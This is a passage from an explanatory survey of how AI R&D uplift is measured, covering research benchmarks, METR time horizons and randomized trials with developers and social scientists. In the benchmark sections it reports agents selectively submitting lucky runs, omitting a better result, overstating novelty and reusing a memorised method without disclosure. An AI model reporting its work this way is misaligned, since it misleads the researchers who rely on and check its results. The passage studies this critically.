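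A real number from the wrong run misleads a reader as much as an invented one and is harder to catch. A program that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the text around the number with the details of the run. Its confirmations were right in 78 of 85 cases, but it confirmed only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were correct.

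Agents can also mislead by leaving things out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the improvement remained once Owen removed the effect of that selection. At Prime Intellect, a Claude agent monitoring progress reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. The Claude agent left out the better result, which Codex had not formally saved, although nobody had told it to skip unsaved results and it reported others in the same answer.

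### The speedrun's rule for accepting records

The main NanoGPT speedrun has a rule that deals with seed noise well. A new record must reach an average validation loss of 3.28 or less, and the October 2025 rules on the project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, require contributors to submit enough runs to show this at *p* < 0.01. If the program's true average were just above 3.28, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

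The rule does not fix the number of runs. If the losses of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.0015, the average must be below about 3.2787 to pass with ten runs, but only below about 3.2794 with 40. A contributor whose program clearly beats the target therefore needs fewer runs than one whose program barely beats it.

The rules don't require this test for changes that only make the code run faster, because in theory such changes can't affect the loss. The holder of record 24 ran the test anyway. Records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun, thinks the cause was a small change he made to numerical constants when re-timing record 21, which he had expected to help slightly. He let the four records stand, and record 26 brought the loss back below the target.

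Record times also depend on the timing rules and the software version. Record 21 originally took 2.933 minutes, but it took 2.997 under new timing rules and 3.014 with a newer version of the PyTorch library. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, counts as an improvement only because record 21 had been timed again under the same conditions. Recent gains are small enough for such differences to matter. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), three students describe dozens of failed experiments before a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one.

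One weakness of the significance test is that, with enough runs, even a negligible improvement becomes statistically significant. An OpenAI contest for small language models avoids this by also requiring a minimum gain. Under its guide to *record submissions*, entrants must beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, at *p* < 0.01.

The test also assumes a single attempt, so it doesn't correct for selecting the best of many attempts. If an agent tests 100 variants whose true average is exactly at the target, each has a 1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. An agent's final program therefore needs a separate test with new seeds.

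### Agents can also repeat the work

Agents may create more results that need checking, but they also make checking cheaper. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested how well the findings of ten management papers held up under different choices of analysis. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours. People have tried to repeat only a small share of published research, and they often failed to get the original result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites large projects that reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

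Agents already do well on some kinds of replication. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent repeated calculations from 111 computational physics papers, limited to those that suited its tools and time limit, and came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numbers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce social science papers without the original code. Even agents that matched individual numbers often struggled to reproduce a whole table or paper.

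Machine learning papers are harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, selected one central result from each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and gave agents enough GPU time to reproduce it. The best agent in each group succeeded on:

- 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models;
- 27% of papers without trained models, so that the agent had to do the training;
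- 15% of papers without code.

For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. The papers and standards differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap. The test of agents included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and gave each agent one try per paper, so it probably understates what the best agents could do. On CORE-Bench, an older and easier test in which agents rerun code that is known to work, recent models have little room left to improve.

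A successful replication by an agent is useful evidence if someone can trace the number to a real run. A failed one is much weaker evidence about the paper. Even when the authors had released everything, every agent failed on most papers, and failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents based on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent teams would.

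Agents save labor but not compute, so the 126 runs in the earlier example would take as many GPU hours as before. People still have to check the surprising cases. At a public challenge to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference, the organizers told their AI judge not to rely on the agents' assessments of their own work, and the organizers rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong.

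## Testing agents on research tasks, and what the scores leave out

When an agent reproduces a paper, it knows what result to aim for. Research benchmarks are usually harder because the agent has to find an improvement that nobody has described to it. Developers of these benchmarks choose a task, the resources the agent may use, a time limit, a scoring rule and a human result for comparison. Each choice affects the score, so the same model can look much more capable on one benchmark than on another.

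### RE-Bench and the effect of the time limit

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven machine learning engineering problems that a program can score. In one of them, the agent gets a working script for fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new examples) and has to make the script run faster without changing what it does. METR put the scores on one scale, with 0 for the code as supplied and 1 for a strong solution that a specialist prepared in advance. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

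Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents improved quickly at first but gained less than the experts from additional time.

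These ratios compare how far each side got in a fixed time, so none of them is a task speedup. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that did compare times. The task was again to speed up a fine-tuning script. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8x speedup over the older model.

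Agents have since overtaken people on some tasks of this type, including Prime Intellect's version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect has run the test 153 times with 18 models, with runs lasting up to eight days. The company likes the task because feedback comes quickly, but it is not strongly convinced that anyone would use the resulting methods to train a real model.

### Rediscovering a published method

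One way to test for new ideas is to take a recent paper and hide its main idea. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this in *ResearchGym* with five papers that had earned distinctions at 2025 conferences. They kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and older comparison methods, but deleted the new method. To check that the task was still solvable, they put the method back and confirmed that it nearly matched the published scores. The agent had a single GPU for up to 24 hours, which makes the benchmark much easier to run than RE-Bench.

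An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods, by 11.5%, but that run also beat the paper's own method. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of the benchmark's 39 sub-tasks, and its scores levelled off after about nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. These models are about a year old, so the success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

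The scoring rule can also make an agent look closer to success than it is. To compare tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the paper's score. If the older method is 80% accurate and the paper's method is 82% accurate, an agent that resubmits the older method scores 80/82, or about 0.98. The agent would score zero if the rule measured the share of the improvement it achieved.

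InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, uses the share of the improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to invent a way to train a language model that would work as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had the SDPO paper in its training data. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

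On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded, after repeating nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score. Their transcripts include reasoning that this would inflate the result. Both also described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, and they count this as a drawback of using AI for research.

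The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one, so knowing the answer helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was still working on the test, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the published score.

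Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI R&D, though they add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Their test covers only one technique. It also compares the agents with a project already known to have succeeded, since failed projects don't become well-known papers. If only one human project in ten leads to something as good as SDPO, an agent as good as the human researchers would still fail nine times out of ten. The result is good evidence that these agents can't be relied on to invent such a technique, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher who has 3,000 GPU-hours.

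### Shadow evaluations

Much research has no agreed score, because deciding what would count as a good answer is part of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave agents the central research question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

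The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving different data from what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credits and full web access.

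The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the second 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all of the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure:

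- Poor judgment about what makes a publishable result. The agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. When AI reviewers objected to the design of an experiment, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
- Failure to start again. One agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.
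- Poor use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- Forgotten instructions. Both papers were longer than the nine pages allowed, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether the agent software had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. The model still made most of the same mistakes. It found a more realistic dataset, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

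Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that were the true rate for each paper, both would still fall short of a weak accept 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The logs are more informative than the grades, because similar failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilots.

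The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been too harsh. Some evidence suggests that the papers really were weak. An AI reviewer that was given only the finished PDFs never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the graders. But it was given no good papers to review, so it might reject everything, and a different AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Blind human review is not very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

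Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they read the logs. They released the reviews and much of the underlying material so others can check their work. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's poor result there may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can do with it.

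### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

A more recent test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), gives much more favorable results for agents on one kind of judgment. It measures how well a model chooses and interprets experiments once somebody has set the problem. The same separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments in every test, so a model gains nothing by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use of an H100, a powerful GPU, or 120 hours of calendar time.

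Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each as the reference. A model that reaches the reference score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

These results are compatible with those of the shadow evaluations. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and a score, so the model can see whether its last experiment helped. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like, and they ran on an older model.

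*TasteVal* also shows how much a trend can depend on the unit of measurement. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The same models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no change in pace. This is probably because scores, like training loss, improve slowly with compute, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large increase in compute.

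### METR's update and the difficulty of measuring

METR's best-known measure avoids benchmark scores by using human working time as the unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long an expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long experts take on each task, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

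chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks.

A horizon of 40 hours describes the difficulty of the tasks in METR's collection. It doesn't mean that the model works for 40 hours or saves a person 40 hours on every task. The model may finish one of METR's tasks in an afternoon or fail after a week.

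In early 2025, the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they could finish tasks that take a person about that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

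The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap.

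The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that timing people on the same tasks, for comparison with the agents, takes more expert work as the tasks get longer. Timing five people on a week-long task takes five weeks of expert work, and some of them may fail. METR's update therefore relies partly on estimates of how long people would need.

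Errors in these human times affect the horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder than the successful attempts alone suggested. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

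Tasks also stop working as intended once new models have been trained on the answers, as happened with Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent SDPO. Sherburn keeps the tasks in *TasteVal* private to prevent this, as Gray Swan does with its tests. When no program can score an answer, experts have to. The two shadow evaluations took days to review, and the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading logs.

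### Why a score can be too high or too low

Benchmark developers prefer tasks that a program can score. AI companies can also train their models most easily on these tasks, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI finds that the measured acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. A benchmark made up mostly of these tasks will therefore tend to overstate how much agents help with the rest of a researcher's job.

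*ResearchGym* shows how strong this selection can be. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers. They removed theoretical work, papers without public code and data, and anything that needed a large GPU, which left 90. They then chose five by hand, partly because a program could score them. This was a sensible way to build a benchmark that anyone can run, but the five papers are not a representative sample of what AI companies work on.

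Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to keep speeding up work with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient. But they don't think this will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest parts of research would then limit the overall speed. As with the plotting scripts in the first section, speeding up one part of the job speeds up the whole much less. If agents do 40% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster, the uplift is only 1.66, although a benchmark drawn from that 40% would show a speedup of 100.

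Scores can also be too low, because most benchmarks don't measure how much an agent helps a person. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did the engineering well and then failed on decisions that a supervisor could have corrected in a short daily meeting. The researchers who wrote the two papers might have saved weeks by giving an agent only the experiments. Epoch AI's task list includes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated each task, where a 3 means that AI does large parts of the work while a person directs it closely. An agent at that level could speed up its users considerably and still fail every test it has to finish alone.

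A little arithmetic shows when an unreliable agent is worth using. Suppose a person needs *T* hours for a task. Briefing the agent and checking its work takes *c* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person does the task from scratch if it fails. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so the task speedup is

*T* / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*)

which is greater than 1 when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a ten-hour task that takes one hour to brief and check, an agent that fails 70% of the time still gives a speedup of 1.25. If checking takes 9.5 hours, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time slows the person down slightly. This is why the misleading reports in Epoch AI's test matter so much for uplift, even though they don't affect the agents' scores once someone has corrected them. Honest reports make *c* smaller.

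Working alone, Fable 5 achieved nothing useful in Epoch AI's test, but in METR's trial it helped people work 1.8 times as fast as they did with an older model. The two tests used very different tasks, and METR's tasks had an obvious score, so these results don't show that Fable 5 would have helped a person invent SDPO.

Those who think the uplift is already large rely mainly on evidence from inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, with no clear bottleneck ahead. That finding is compatible with the failures in the shadow evaluations if people supply the judgment and agents do the rest of the work.

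The disagreement is mostly about how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving things that companies can already measure, agents could speed it up a great deal without ever writing a good paper on their own. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much depends on open-ended research, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress.

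### What a task collection needs before it can support an uplift claim

The tasks have to come from real work and be weighted by how much time researchers spend on them. Epoch AI's task list is a possible starting point because it includes work that benchmarks rarely cover, such as keeping large computing clusters running, but the tasks on it shouldn't all count equally. If a researcher spends ten hours a week debugging and ten minutes naming files, debugging should have sixty times the weight. One way to get the weights right is to pick random hours from researchers' calendars and test the agent on whatever they were doing.

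The measured uplift also depends on when the sampled hours of work come from. In METR's example of documents and pull requests, the mix of work from before AI gave a much lower uplift than the mix with AI. Sampling from both periods would at least show how much the results differ. Epoch AI also warns that AI systems may eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

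Agents should receive tasks in the same state as researchers do. Garikaparthi and colleagues cleaned up each code base, installed the software and wrote a clear description of the goal before the agent started. This prevents failures unrelated to research ability, but in practice somebody has to do this preparation, and it can take longer than the agent's part. A comparison with human researchers should count that time toward the agent's total, along with the hours people spend checking its results and its other expenses. The human total should include salaries and the compute for experiments, including those for projects that failed.

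Finally, the collection needs attempts by people as well as agents. Published papers are a poor substitute because they are selected successes, and readers seldom know how much time and compute went into them. *TasteVal* is better because its experts attempted the same tasks under a compute limit. However, with as few as two experts per task, its confidence interval runs from a small advantage to a more than fourfold one.

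RE-Bench and *TasteVal* compare a person with an agent, which shows whether the agent could replace the person on that task. Measuring uplift requires comparing a group of people working without AI to a similar group working with it, given the same GPU hours and deadline. A third group, the agent working alone, is also useful. If the agent does as well alone as the people who use it, they are adding little and could spend their time on something else.

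## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Nobody can observe how long work done with AI would have taken without it, but randomly assigning tasks makes it possible to estimate this. Suppose a group of people has 200 tasks and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to use AI. The two sets of tasks will contain about the same mix of easy and hard ones, so the average time for tasks done without AI estimates the average time the others would have taken without it. If people chose for themselves, they would use AI where they expected it to help, and the two sets of tasks would differ from the start.

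### What to assign and what to measure

Experimenters can assign AI to tasks or to people. When each person does some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between people cancel out, so a small group is enough. However, participants can then keep particular tasks out of the experiment. Assigning each person to one condition for the whole experiment prevents this, but the differences in skill no longer cancel out.

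How much that matters depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people's times on the same task have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural logarithm scale, so a typical person differs from the average by a factor of about 1.65. By the sample-size formula used earlier for training runs, detecting a speedup of 1.2 takes 118 people in each group, while detecting a speedup of 3 takes only about four. In practice it takes a few more than four, because such small groups give a poor estimate of the noise. A very large uplift is therefore easy to detect if people agree to work without AI.

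Experimenters also have to decide whether to measure time or value. A May survey by METR (2026) asked about both, defining speed as the raw difference in how long tasks take and value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Value is closer to researcher uplift, but measuring it requires someone to judge the work, and the judge may be able to tell which pieces involved AI.

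The last choice is whether to give everyone the same task or let people do their own work. A fixed task makes results easy to compare, but it may suit AI unusually well or badly. People's own work is more realistic, but they then control which tasks enter the experiment, and this became a serious problem for METR.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of perceived uplift.

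The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It applied to people using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. They completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, reporting them separately for returning and new developers.

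| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, but both new intervals include no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable. It believes, mostly from participants' reports, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how large the change was.

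The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing share of developers declined to join. Those who expect the most from AI have the most reason to decline. If their expectations are at all accurate, the experiment missed the people AI helps most, and the measured speedup is too low.

Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though METR paid by the hour. Withholding such tasks also makes the measured speedup too low, and a few missing tasks can have a large effect. For example, a developer might have 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, 80 of them take nine hours each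 and the other 20 take one hour each. The true speedup is 1,000 hours divided by 740, or 1.35. If the developer withholds the 20 tasks on which AI saves the most time, the measured speedup is 800 divided by 720, or 1.11.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI mainly caused the refusals and withheld tasks, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The pay cut therefore pushes the estimate in the same direction and makes the two trials harder to compare, because some developers who refused $50 might have accepted $150.

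METR considered several other problems less severe:

- Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time without AI is too short and the speedup too low.
- The quality of the work sometimes differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation a developer wrote. The bias could go either way, depending on which condition produced the better work.
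- Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Counting all the waiting makes AI look slower than it is, while forgetting the minutes spent checking on the agent makes it look faster.
- Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so the tasks in the experiment may be unlike their other work.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. This is reasonable, since all the problems that bias the estimate in a clear direction lower it. METR also thinks that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the data can't distinguish a true speedup of 1.3 from one of 3, because developers withheld the tasks that would show the difference. Some developers report very high speedups, but the first trial showed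 that such reports can be very wrong.

METR has proposed a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay. If AI triples some people's speed, even a handful of them working without it for a few days would show this. Another proposed remedy is to assign each person, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from withholding tasks but give them a stronger reason to refuse to take part.

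### Comparing two models

Developers who won't give up AI may still agree to use a slightly older model. METR took this approach in the pilot where it measured a 1.8x speedup on a fine-tuning script. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5, released in June, or Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and gave everyone eight hours.

This design avoids most of the problems of the earlier trials. Nobody has to work by hand, and there is only one task, so nobody can withhold any. The eight hours included only active human work, which makes it clearer how to treat the time an agent spends running on its own.

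The pilot does not show how fast people would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a tenth, Fable 5 made them about 1.6 times as fast. One could compare each new model with the one before it and multiply the results, but any errors would multiply too. Three successive speedups of 1.8 times multiply to 5.8, while three of 1.5 times multiply to 3.4. This method would also still need a comparison between the oldest model and no AI.

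A speedup measured by the time needed to match a result can also look large when the results are close, as with the compute multipliers in *TasteVal*. If progress on the script is slow after the first few hours, a slightly better result corresponds to many more hours of work. The factor of 1.8 does save time for someone who only wants to match the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight hours, but it doesn't mean that the Fable 5 users' final script was 1.8 times as fast.

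The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a different way to avoid asking anyone to work without AI. Experts estimate how long a set of tasks would have taken an engineer in 2022, and the experimenters time people doing them with the latest AI. In the post's example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might have taken 80 hours. The time without AI is a guess, so if the interpreter would actually have taken 40 hours, the measured speedup is twice as high as it should be.

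### The Fable 5 suspension

An accidental experiment also tested Fable 5 in people's ordinary work. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive cut off access to it, and customers regained access on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these 19 days to test whether Fable 5 helped developers finish more work. Most developers who lost access switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks.

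Hua collected public pull requests from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and checked whether each one was merged, or accepted into its project, within seven days. The treated group was 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. For developer *i* on day *t*, the model is

*Y*<sub>*it*</sub> = *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *β*<sub>phase</sub> + *ε*<sub>*it*</sub>

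*Y* is 1 if the pull request was merged in time and 0 if not. *α* accounts for lasting differences between developers, *γ* accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and *ε* is noise. The *β* terms apply only to the Fable 5 users. They measure how much this group's merge rate in each phase differs from its rate during the suspension, beyond any change in the control group. Statisticians call this a *difference-in-differences* design. For example, if the Fable 5 users' rate fell from 94% to 92% when they lost the model while the control group's fell from 92% to 91%, the estimated effect of having Fable 5 would be one percentage point.

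Hua averaged the two phases with access and found that Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers used the model in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension, but in only 27% after access returned. Adjusting for this partial use gives a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Hua tested this assumption by comparing the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. The difference should have been zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, which is larger in size than the effect Hua was trying to measure, although its interval, from −6.2 to +1.1, includes zero.

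Merge rates are also a poor measure of how much a model helps. Developers in the treated group were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the author considered the work finished. The merge rate could have stayed the same even if Fable 5 had halved the time it took to write each change.

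The number of merged pull requests would be more informative, but the suspension doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how the model affected it. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward, so losing the model did not visibly slow them down. However, the control developers' output fell sharply over the same weeks because of how Hua had sampled them, so they can't serve as a comparison.

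Hua therefore also looked at other upgrades in 2026, in which developers chose to move to a newer Claude model. After five upgrades, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). This makes a large jump in finished changes unlikely. But the comparison covers only the weeks just before and after each release, which leaves people little time to take on more ambitious work, and a small fix counts the same as a major feature.

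The data are also incomplete. Only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code include the model's name in their description, and the suspension estimate uses about 7% of the treated developers' pull requests. When Hua included all of those developers' pull requests, the estimate was 0.5 points, but so few of them mentioned Fable 5 that an effect would have been hard to detect.

Holding the developers constant did prevent one serious mistake. Across the five upgrades, the share of the same developers' pull requests that failed an automated check barely changed. When all developers were counted, that share appeared to fall from 22.8% to 11.0% after the release of Claude Opus 5, which looks like a large improvement in code quality, but Hua found that different developers were opening pull requests after the upgrade.

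Hua's result and METR's 1.8 can both be right. METR compared Fable 5 with an older model on a demanding task where better ideas kept improving the result, and measured how long the work took. Hua measured whether changes were completed, and the older model could probably have handled most of them too. Hua suspects this is the main reason for the null result, since developers tend to give agents simple, clearly described tasks. If so, a stronger model adds little until people give it harder tasks. Neither comparison shows what the developers would have done without any AI.

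### A trial with social scientists

Anthropic's trial with social scientists included a group that received no AI from the experimenters, and followed participants' own work for six months. According to MIT's recruitment notice, Anthropic donated the Claude Code accounts, and participants who did not get one would be paid instead. People had no reason to refuse to take part, because nobody had to give anything up.

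*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study in which researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. They separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents and randomized the other 960. Of these, 400 received two months of a paid plan that includes Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 formed the control group. About 80% of each group answered the final survey.

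Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post significantly more papers. Faisal puts the increase in papers at 3.5%, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six aspects of quality and found no difference between the groups.

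The outcomes were self-reported, and people who have just received a free tool may be quicker to count a new idea as a project. But the researchers had registered the outcomes in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked best. Anthropic paid for the accounts and published the findings, but it is unlikely to have wanted a null result on papers.

Some people in the control group also used AI. A quarter used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those offered Claude Code. The shares were 35% and 42% for analysis, and 28% and 39% for checking whether results were robust. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering access, which is smaller than the effect of using AI. If an offer leads ten more people in every hundred to use AI for a step, and each of them finishes 30% more papers as a result, the group's output rises by only 3%. The groups probably differed somewhat more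 in their AI use than in these shares, because some people offered Claude Code may have switched from a chatbot to an agent for the same step.

Low take-up is common in experiments that give people AI tools. Hua cites a field experiment at one company in which only 44% of the developers given a coding tool had adopted it after 29 weeks. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable, but estimating the effect of using a tool, rather than being given it, requires further assumptions.

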